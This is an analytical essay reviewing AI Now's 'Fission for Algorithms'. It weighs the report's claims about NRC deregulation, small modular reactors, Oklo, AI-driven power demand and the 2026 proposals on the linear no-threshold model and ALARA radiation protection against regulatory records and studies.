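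On November 23 the NRC added guidance that matches its requirements in some basic areas to the evidence a DOE or military project might have produced. Headwaters Wire's *NRC issues guidance on licensing reactor designs DOE or DOW previously authorized* (2026) notes that the guidance is optional and does not cover every requirement.

### The other rules of 2026

The October rule was the first major change to reactor regulations that the NRC completed under the order. The agency's larger projects are the 553-page overhaul proposed in July, which covers a plant's life from the choice of site to decommissioning, and a second proposal from September. According to the agency's summary, carried by Newsroom America, the September proposal would cut outdated requirements and give existing plants and new applicants more flexibility based on risk. The NRC is not known to have finalized either proposal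 by early December, when the president's deadline had already passed. A separate set of rules for very small reactors was also still a proposal in October.

The NRC has moved faster to change procedures that slow its decisions. A rule published on November 3 sets deadlines for hearings in which someone contests a licence. The investment newsletter *The NRC Put a Clock on Reactor Hearings* (Gayed, 2026) reports that the evidence stage should now take about 3.5 to 4.5 months, down from nine or more in some cases. Opponents who need to hire an engineer and examine thousands of pages will have less time to do so.

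Nine days later the NRC announced its rule narrowing the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. The agency's March schedule had listed apparently the same rule under a blunter title, "Rescission of Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Functions". According to *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums* by Gayed (2026), the rule ends the committee's mandatory review of 85 licence renewals, and the public has until December 17 to comment. In the release carried by Newsroom America, the committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supported the change and said it reflected the committee's mission to advise on advanced designs.

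The change is easier to defend for a routine renewal than for a new reactor, and the committee will still examine novel designs. But an old plant can also develop an unexpected problem, and without automatic review, the committee will look at it only after somebody recognizes it.

Two senior Democrats in Congress, Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur, questioned whether the NRC had properly studied the combined effect of its changes and were particularly concerned about its proposal on radiation protection. In a September letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), they counted 27 rulemakings affecting 47 regulations, along with 71 guidance documents. They asked for the safety analysis behind each change, the written objections of NRC staff, and a list of any reviews or inspections that the agency had delayed or narrowed to make time for the rewriting.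 They also asked what evidence would lead the NRC to restore a requirement it had removed. This is a good question because, with so many rules changing at once, a decline in safety would be hard to trace to any one of them.

### The case against small modular reactors

Technology companies have put much of their hope in small modular reactors (SMRs). Each produces up to about 300 megawatts, and their makers plan to assemble them largely from factory-built parts. Guerra and Khlaaf doubt that SMRs can be ready in time or be as safe as their makers promise.

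Very few small modular reactors exist. In the introduction to *Fission for Algorithms*, Guerra and Khlaaf count five in operation worldwide, but later they count four, with five more under construction and 62 in design. Both passages cite the same IAEA catalogue, so the introduction probably gives the construction figure by mistake. Either number is tiny for an industry promising to power data centers within a few years.

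The first plant of any design tends to be slow and expensive to build because its builders are still finding problems. Costs fall as they repeat the work, and SMR developers hope to repeat it many times. Guerra and Khlaaf accept that this may happen but say the savings come too late for the first customers. They also note that several developers have made their reactors bigger. NuScale and Holtec doubled the size of their modules, and Oklo, a California startup, went from 1.5 megawatts to 15 and was considering 50. These changes suggest that the original sizes were too small to be profitable.

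Supporters answer the safety objection by pointing out that a small reactor contains less radioactive material, so an accident in one can release less. They also note that many designs use passive cooling, in which gravity and natural circulation remove heat without pumps or outside power.

Guerra and Khlaaf reply that a company will usually put several modules on one site, where one event could disable them all. In a hypothetical example, if each of two modules has a 1-in-100,000 chance per year of losing its cooling, and the causes are unrelated, both will fail in the same year about once in 10 billion years. If a flood big enough to disable both comes once in a million years, it is 10,000 times as likely as coincidence to cause a double failure.

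Guerra and Khlaaf's comparison with Fukushima is less convincing. Several reactors there failed after losing the electricity that ran their cooling systems, and passive cooling is meant to remove that dependence on electricity. An earthquake, a fault in a shared control room or a common construction defect could still affect many modules, but how badly depends on the design. Guerra and Khlaaf call SMRs "highly coupled" in general, though developers can separate the modules' safety systems.

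The best example in Fission for Algorithms is NuScale's passive emergency system, which has no pumps to break. NRC staff found in 2020 that the system could still fail in a way that was easy to miss, by leaving the cooling water short of the boron that helps keep the reactor shut down after an accident. The episode shows why a new design needs reviewers with time to look for unfamiliar problems. It is not evidence that passive reactors are unsafe, because the NRC went on to certify the design in 2023 and approve a larger version in 2025.

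Some proposals would also remove older protections, including reinforced concrete containment, motor-driven emergency pumps and strict quality checks on backup equipment. Removing the pumps makes sense if the reactor can cool itself without them, but removing containment is harder to justify because it protects the public when engineers have misunderstood how the reactor behaves, as it did at Three Mile Island.

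Guerra and Khlaaf also object to the waste from SMRs. They cite a 2022 Stanford-led study which found that some SMRs would produce more waste, and more complicated waste, per unit of energy than large plants. That would raise the cost of disposal but has little bearing on the risk of an accident.

### Oklo's refused application

Many of these concerns apply to Oklo, a company that wants to supply data centers with power and has been backed by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. In January 2022 the NRC denied Oklo's first application because the company had not provided enough information, despite "multiple information requests, audits and public meetings". Guerra and Khlaaf conclude that Oklo did not understand what a license requires. Oklo later changed its design substantially, resumed talks with the NRC and joined DOE's pilot program.

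*Fission for Algorithms* suggests that the company may therefore no longer need an NRC licence. That is true of a test reactor within the program, but DOE's promise to speed up later NRC licensing implies that commercial plants will still need one. The NRC could also have denied the application under the 18-month limit, since the order makes an exception for an applicant's failures. But the commissioners' position has changed since 2022, when they could refuse a well-connected company without risking their jobs.

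### Review times and power by 2030

Reviews have become faster, but much of the improvement came before the new rules. The NRC approved Kairos Power's Hermes 2 before Trump returned to office, and it completed TerraPower's 18-month review partly under pressure from the order but without the rewritten reactor rules. These cases weaken both the argument that the agency needed a wholesale revision to work quickly and the fear that any 18-month review must be careless. But both reviews were for construction permits, which require a later application for an operating licence, and Hermes 2 closely resembled a reactor the staff had already examined.

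Guerra and Khlaaf's doubts about the supply of power seem justified. Under the companies' announced plans, Microsoft's deal to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island would provide 835 megawatts, and Google's deal to restart the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa would provide up to 615. Hermes 2, part of Google's agreement with Kairos, would add 50 in 2030. Together they would provide up to 1.5 gigawatts by the end of 2030 if none of the projects is delayed, and all but 50 megawatts would come from old reactors of conventional design. Contracts to buy electricity from plants that are already running add nothing to the total supply.

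Other small reactors may join them. The date in a June 2026 Washington Examiner headline, *Small nuclear reactors could be operational by 2030, chief regulator says*, is two years later than the 2028 target that Guerra and Khlaaf criticized. A handful of first units would still leave the total far short of even the lower end of the industry's 5-to-50-gigawatt request. Faster licensing can't do much to close that gap, because builders still need fuel, parts, workers and time.

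### AI and the older campaign for deregulation

The subtitle of *Fission for Algorithms* describes the undermining of nuclear regulation "in service of AI". Trump's orders give that reading some support. A companion order signed the same day refers to "a global race to dominate in artificial intelligence", and another directs DOE to treat AI data centers at its sites as critical defense facilities and to use its land for reactors that power them.

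But the campaign to speed up the NRC began before the AI boom. Executive Order 14300 bases its fixed deadlines on a law from 2019. AI appears in the order once, alongside quantum computing, in a list of industries that need power. Trump's other reasons for the order include energy independence, jobs and the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal.

The clearest precedent is the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which the Senate passed by 88 votes to 2. In it, Congress told the NRC to regulate efficiently and not to "unnecessarily limit" nuclear energy or its benefits. Trump quoted that language as the basis for his own order, but he went beyond it by telling the agency that its mission includes "facilitating nuclear power".

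AI seems to have made an existing campaign for a faster NRC more urgent and brought the nuclear industry rich new customers. The people who wanted a faster NRC in 2019 would still want one if the data center boom ended, so a policy aimed only at AI companies would leave most of the pressure on the agency.

### Restoring independence and refusing AI firms

Restoring the NRC's independence, as AI Now recommends, has become much harder since *Trump v. Slaughter*. If Congress restored commissioners' old protection from being fired, it couldn't expect the courts to uphold it. A future president could cancel the February 2025 order and promise not to fire commissioners over safety decisions, but the next president could reverse both.

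Congress could still make interference harder to hide. It could write important safety requirements into law, require the NRC to publish staff objections before it votes, and restore the advisory committee's automatic reviews. A president could still replace a commissioner, but the replacement would have to explain away the public record.

The call to reject nuclear expansion for AI firms is weaker. A reactor's risk to its neighbors is the same whoever buys the electricity, and a plant paid for by Google could supply homes for decades after a data center closes. Guerra and Khlaaf want more nuclear power to cut carbon emissions, and few other customers are as willing to pay for the expensive first units. Their objection is stronger when an AI company takes the output of an existing plant and leaves other users to find a replacement, or when regulators shorten a safety review to meet the company's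 timetable. Regulators could address both problems without barring AI companies from buying nuclear power.

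## Radiation limits and the duty to go below them

In Executive Order 14300, President Trump also told the NRC to reconsider how it protects people from small doses of radiation, singling out the linear no-threshold model (LNT) of cancer risk and the duty to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). Guerra and Khlaaf defend both standards and object that the White House attacked them without offering a scientifically supported alternative.

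### How the linear model works

The model is a single multiplication:

added lifetime risk of fatal cancer = risk coefficient × dose

Doses are in millisieverts (mSv), a unit that weights radiation by its effect on the body. Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, puts the average American's dose at about 6.2 mSv a year from natural and human-made sources. In a proposed rule of July 2026, the NRC used a coefficient for the added risk of dying of cancer of 0.00005 per mSv, which it called widely accepted and probably conservative. At that rate, 1 mSv adds a risk of 1 in 20,000, and 50 mSv adds 1 in 400. Receiving 1 mSv every year for 70 years would raise a person's risk of dying of cancer from about 20 percent to 20.35 percent.

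That high baseline makes small effects very hard to detect. Suppose 100,000 people each receive 10 mSv. The model predicts 50 extra cancer deaths on top of about 20,000, but chance alone would typically move the total by about 130. At 100 mSv each, the model predicts 500 extra deaths, which a careful study could detect. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose recommendations most countries follow, therefore relies on data from survivors of the atomic bombings of Japan. Their extra cancer risk is proportional to dose down to about 100 mSv, but below that the data are too noisy to show whether the pattern continues. The model assumes that it does, all the way down to zero.

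### The limits and the duty beneath them

US law sets an annual radiation dose limit of 50 mSv for workers and 1 mSv for members of the public. ALARA requires companies to keep doses below those limits where the benefit justifies the cost. If a plant's workers receive 20 mSv a year, the plant is well within the limit, but its operator still has to consider whether a shield or a better work plan could reduce the dose at a reasonable price.

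NRC guidance values that benefit at $5,200 (in 2014 dollars) per person-rem avoided, or $520 per person-mSv, where a person-mSv is 1 mSv to one person. Suppose a shield would spare ten workers 2 mSv each per year for ten years. It would avoid 200 person-mSv, worth $104,000, so the shield would be reasonable at $60,000 but not at $300,000. By the linear model, 200 person-mSv corresponds to a 1 percent chance of one cancer death, so the guidance implies a value of roughly $10 million per death prevented.

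*Fission for Algorithms* gives a radiation limit for the public that is five times too high, which makes the existing protection look weaker than it is. Guerra and Khlaaf write that many countries follow the ICRP in allowing members of the public 5 mSv in any one year. The correct figure is 1 mSv, which the NRC adopted in 1991 in line with the ICRP's newer recommendations. Under US rules, 5 mSv is the most the NRC can currently allow when a licensee applies for an exception.

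*Fission for Algorithms* gives the ICRP's dose limits for workers, which are an average of 20 mSv a year over five years and no more than 50 mSv in any single year. The United States never adopted the 20 mSv average. The NRC rejected it in 1991, and in 2012 the commissioners turned down a staff recommendation to prepare a lower limit.

### The case against the two standards

Critics of the linear no-threshold (LNT) model correctly point out that evidence of harm below 100 mSv is weak, but this does not show that such doses are safe. Guerra and Khlaaf note that some researchers think the model understates the risk at low doses, and they accuse critics of citing only studies that suggest it overstates the risk.

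Studies of nuclear workers have begun to fill the gap. The largest, INWORKS, followed 309,932 workers in France, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its 2023 results in the *BMJ* linked each gray of radiation (about 1,000 mSv for the gamma rays that gave these workers most of their dose) to a 52 percent higher death rate from solid cancers. The link remained when the researchers looked only at doses below 100 mSv. By a rough conversion, 100 mSv would add about one percentage point to a 20 percent baseline risk of dying from solid cancer, twice what the NRC's coefficient predicts. The researchers lacked individual smoking records, but excluding lung cancer changed the estimate only modestly. Pappas says such studies suggest a risk below 100 millirem, but that equals 1 mSv, so the unit is probably a mistake.

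The NRC also cites a 2020 analysis of low-dose studies, which concluded that if a threshold exists, it is no higher than 10 mSv. That is well below the annual limit for workers.

Critics also point out that cells repair damaged DNA or destroy themselves when they cannot, and that they have more time to do so when a dose is spread over months. Some go further and argue for hormesis, the idea that a little radiation is good for people. Scientists already allow for repair by using a gentler slope at low doses. But as NRC staff wrote in 2012, a true threshold could exist only if repair were completely effective or if a single track of radiation could do no harm.

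The toxicologist Edward Calabrese has argued that the scientists who promoted LNT in an influential 1956 report ignored contrary evidence for ideological reasons. Even if he is right, the model now has to be judged on the decades of data collected since. The UN's scientific committee on radiation, the ICRP and the IAEA have all kept the model, and Guerra and Khlaaf stress that there is no robust human data for either a threshold or hormesis.

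The strongest complaint is about cost. Emily Caffrey, a health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, told Pappas that in practice companies drove doses as low as possible and "the 'reasonable' part got lost." The NRC says that companies differ widely in how much they will spend to avoid a given dose, and that their benchmarks are generally far above $5,200 per person-rem. A plant that spends $50,000 per person-rem pays about $100 million for each death it would prevent under the model.

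Guerra and Khlaaf answer that this is a misuse of ALARA. The principle already takes cost into account, so regulators can correct excessive caution without abandoning ALARA. They also doubt that ALARA explains much of the delay in building reactors.

The NRC took a similar position in 2021, when it denied three petitions asking it to abandon LNT. The petitioners wanted to double the workers' limit to 100 mSv, raise the public limit to the same level and end the lower limits for children and pregnant women. The agency replied that no authoritative scientific body supported hormesis as a basis for regulation. It added that ALARA required companies to take reasonable measures, not to reach the lowest possible dose.

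### What the NRC proposed in 2026

Trump's order called the two standards "flawed" and told the NRC to consider "determinate radiation limits", fixed doses that would separate acceptable from unacceptable exposure. DOE has already stopped using ALARA, according to McDermott's *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (2026), an Associated Press report. Companies that build test reactors under DOE's pilot program may therefore start them up without a duty to keep doses below the limits where reasonably achievable.

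The NRC published its own proposal in July 2026 and largely agreed with the international bodies on the science. It found "no consensus-supported, regulation-ready alternative" to LNT and kept the linear relationship as the basis for its rules. It also rejected a system built only on fixed limits, because there is no scientific consensus on a dose below which radiation cannot cause cancer.

But the agency proposed to delete ALARA from almost all its regulations and replace it with a "graded approach to dose management", in which set precautions apply as doses rise. This would keep the existing requirements that workers who may receive more than 1 mSv a year have radiation training and that companies generally monitor workers' individual doses above 5 mSv. A company could use the $5,200 test to show that extra measures such as shielding cost too much. NRC guidance would let companies ignore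 projected public doses below 0.25 mSv a year and apply the cost test between 0.25 and 1 mSv.

The cost test depends on the linear model, because the NRC calculated the $5,200 by multiplying the value of a life by the cancer risk per unit of dose. For doses high enough to trigger the test, the new approach is close to ALARA with a dollar value set on each unit of dose. This weakens the claim that the NRC has abandoned the underlying science. It also suggests that Guerra and Khlaaf were right that the agency could fix how ALARA was applied without giving up the principle, since it could have added the same test to the existing rule. The NRC considered a clarification but decided that it would not last.

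NRC chairman Ho Nieh told reporters that the agency was "just removing the ambiguity" and that exposure standards for workers and the public were not changing. He expected little change at existing large reactors but said that developers of smaller ones could move faster with clearer rules. Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) notes that current licensees could keep their radiation programs as they are. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the industry's main complaint is that "reasonable" is subjective, which has exposed companies to demands that the safety case did not justify.

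Nieh's statement is true of the standard annual limits, but the proposal would make exceptions easier to get. An exception to the public limit now cannot allow more than 5 mSv a year, and the NRC designed the process for facilities that already existed in 1991. The new process would have no fixed ceiling and be open to any applicant. The NRC would still require a justification in each case, and says it would probably limit exceptions that apply outside a plant's site to short periods or small populations.

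Workers could also receive up to 100 mSv in one year, twice the normal limit, by using allowance left over from the previous four. Someone who had received 10 mSv in each of those years would have 210 mSv left of a five-year total of 250, but could receive only 100 of it in the current year. The existing rules already allow 250 mSv over five years, and the linear model ties cancer risk to total dose, so moving exposure between years does not add risk by itself. The danger is that companies would use more of the allowance, since the current process for exceeding the annual limit is so burdensome that none has reported using it since 1991.

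In the change most likely to affect a plant's neighbors, the NRC would raise its benchmark for routine radioactive emissions to air from 0.1 to 0.25 mSv a year. Pappas reports that 0.25 would also replace the current wastewater objective of 0.03 mSv. Under the linear model, the added risk of fatal cancer from 70 years of exposure is about 1 in 2,900 at 0.1 mSv a year and 1 in 1,100 at 0.25. These risks are small, and actual doses have been lower. When the Environmental Protection Agency studied air emissions from 412 facilities, most gave nobody more than 0.01 mSv a year and none exceeded 0.1.

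Health physicists disagree about whether doses will stay that low. Amir Bahadori, who directs the nuclear engineering program at Kansas State University, told Pappas it was not apparent to him that they would stay low "without that regulatory pressure". Libby McClure, an epidemiologist who works with the Union of Concerned Scientists on the health effects of the Hanford nuclear site, expects more harm to communities near nuclear plants and thinks researchers have underestimated the effects of public exposure.

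David Richardson, a radiation epidemiologist at the University of California, Irvine, objects to the worker limit itself. He calculates that receiving 50 mSv every year of a career would add about 20 percentage points to a worker's lifetime risk of cancer, far above what regulators accept for other workplace carcinogens. Under the NRC's risk coefficient, which covers only deaths, 40 years at that dose would add 10 points. Hardly anyone receives such doses, which the NRC credits to efforts based on ALARA. Richardson's objection already applies to the current limit, but it would become more pressing if the duty to stay far below that limit were removed.

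The NRC estimates that the change would save the industry only $9.53 million a year. Even if all of it went to the 94 US power reactors, each would save about $100,000 a year, while a new plant can cost more than $30 billion. Yet the agency lists "global competition in the development of advanced, energy-intensive technologies like artificial intelligence" among the reasons for urgent action. This directly supports Guerra and Khlaaf's claim that officials are using AI to justify looser standards, here for a change that would do very little to supply AI with power.

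The proposal was not known to be final as of early December 2026, and its target date had slipped twice. Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a group that promotes advanced reactors, listed the final rule for November 23, 2026. The group's July timeline (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, 2026) gave December 31. By September, after public comments closed on August 31, the group had moved the date to February 17, 2027.

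### Routine doses and accidents

Guerra and Khlaaf argue that dropping LNT and ALARA would also weaken protection against accidents. They reason that a lower estimate of harm per unit of dose would make every possible release look less serious in a probabilistic risk assessment, so designers could justify fewer safety systems.

ALARA mainly governs the doses people receive from a plant's normal operation, which the plant can measure and adjust. Protection against accidents comes from barriers, backup systems and limits on the dose that a hypothetical accident may cause, so deleting ALARA does not remove a containment building or a cooling pump. The LNT model is used in accident calculations, but the NRC has kept it, so the mechanism that Guerra and Khlaaf describe would operate only if the agency later lowered the model's coefficient or introduced a threshold.

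However, the July proposal would loosen accident protection more directly. For the worst hypothetical accident, NRC guidance accepts a calculated dose of up to 250 mSv at the edge of the site. It holds some other accidents to a stricter standard of 63 or 25 mSv because they are more likely. The NRC now proposes a single figure of 100 mSv for all of these. Under the linear model, the added cancer risk for someone who received the full dose would rise from 1 in 800 at 25 mSv to 1 in 200 at 100 mSv.

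In its defense, the agency says that these accidents remain very improbable, that the calculations are conservative and that doses below 100 mSv do not cause immediate tissue damage. It also says that cancer risks below that level have quite possibly been overestimated. Guerra and Khlaaf warned about this last kind of reasoning, which fits poorly with the NRC's decision to keep the linear model because it had found nothing better.

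The practical effect would depend on which components, if any, were no longer required under the looser figure. The NRC complains that a plant sometimes needs urgent permission to keep running when a component required to meet the stricter figures breaks down. The 250 mSv criterion for the worst accident would stay, so the proposal gives little reason to fear that safety barriers would be removed wholesale. But Guerra and Khlaaf were right to expect that doubts about low doses would spread from routine exposure to accident design.

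### What rejecting the rollback would mean

AI Now asks the federal government to reject the rollback and reinstate global standards for radiation protection. The public limit doesn't need reinstating, because the NRC has kept it at 1 mSv. Bringing back ALARA for workers would only restore the earlier US standard, which was already looser than the ICRP's. Meeting the global standard would require lowering the annual limit for workers, which the NRC declined to do long before the AI boom.

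The recommendation would be more useful if it named the provisions that matter most. The NRC could adopt the cost test, which addresses the best complaint against ALARA, and still keep the 5 mSv ceiling on public exceptions, the stricter figures for more likely accidents, and the annual reports on radioactive releases. Under the proposal, a plant whose releases stay below 0.25 mSv a year would only have to retain the data for inspectors. If doses near reactors rose from 0.01 mSv to 0.2 mSv, people living nearby might have no public record of the increase.
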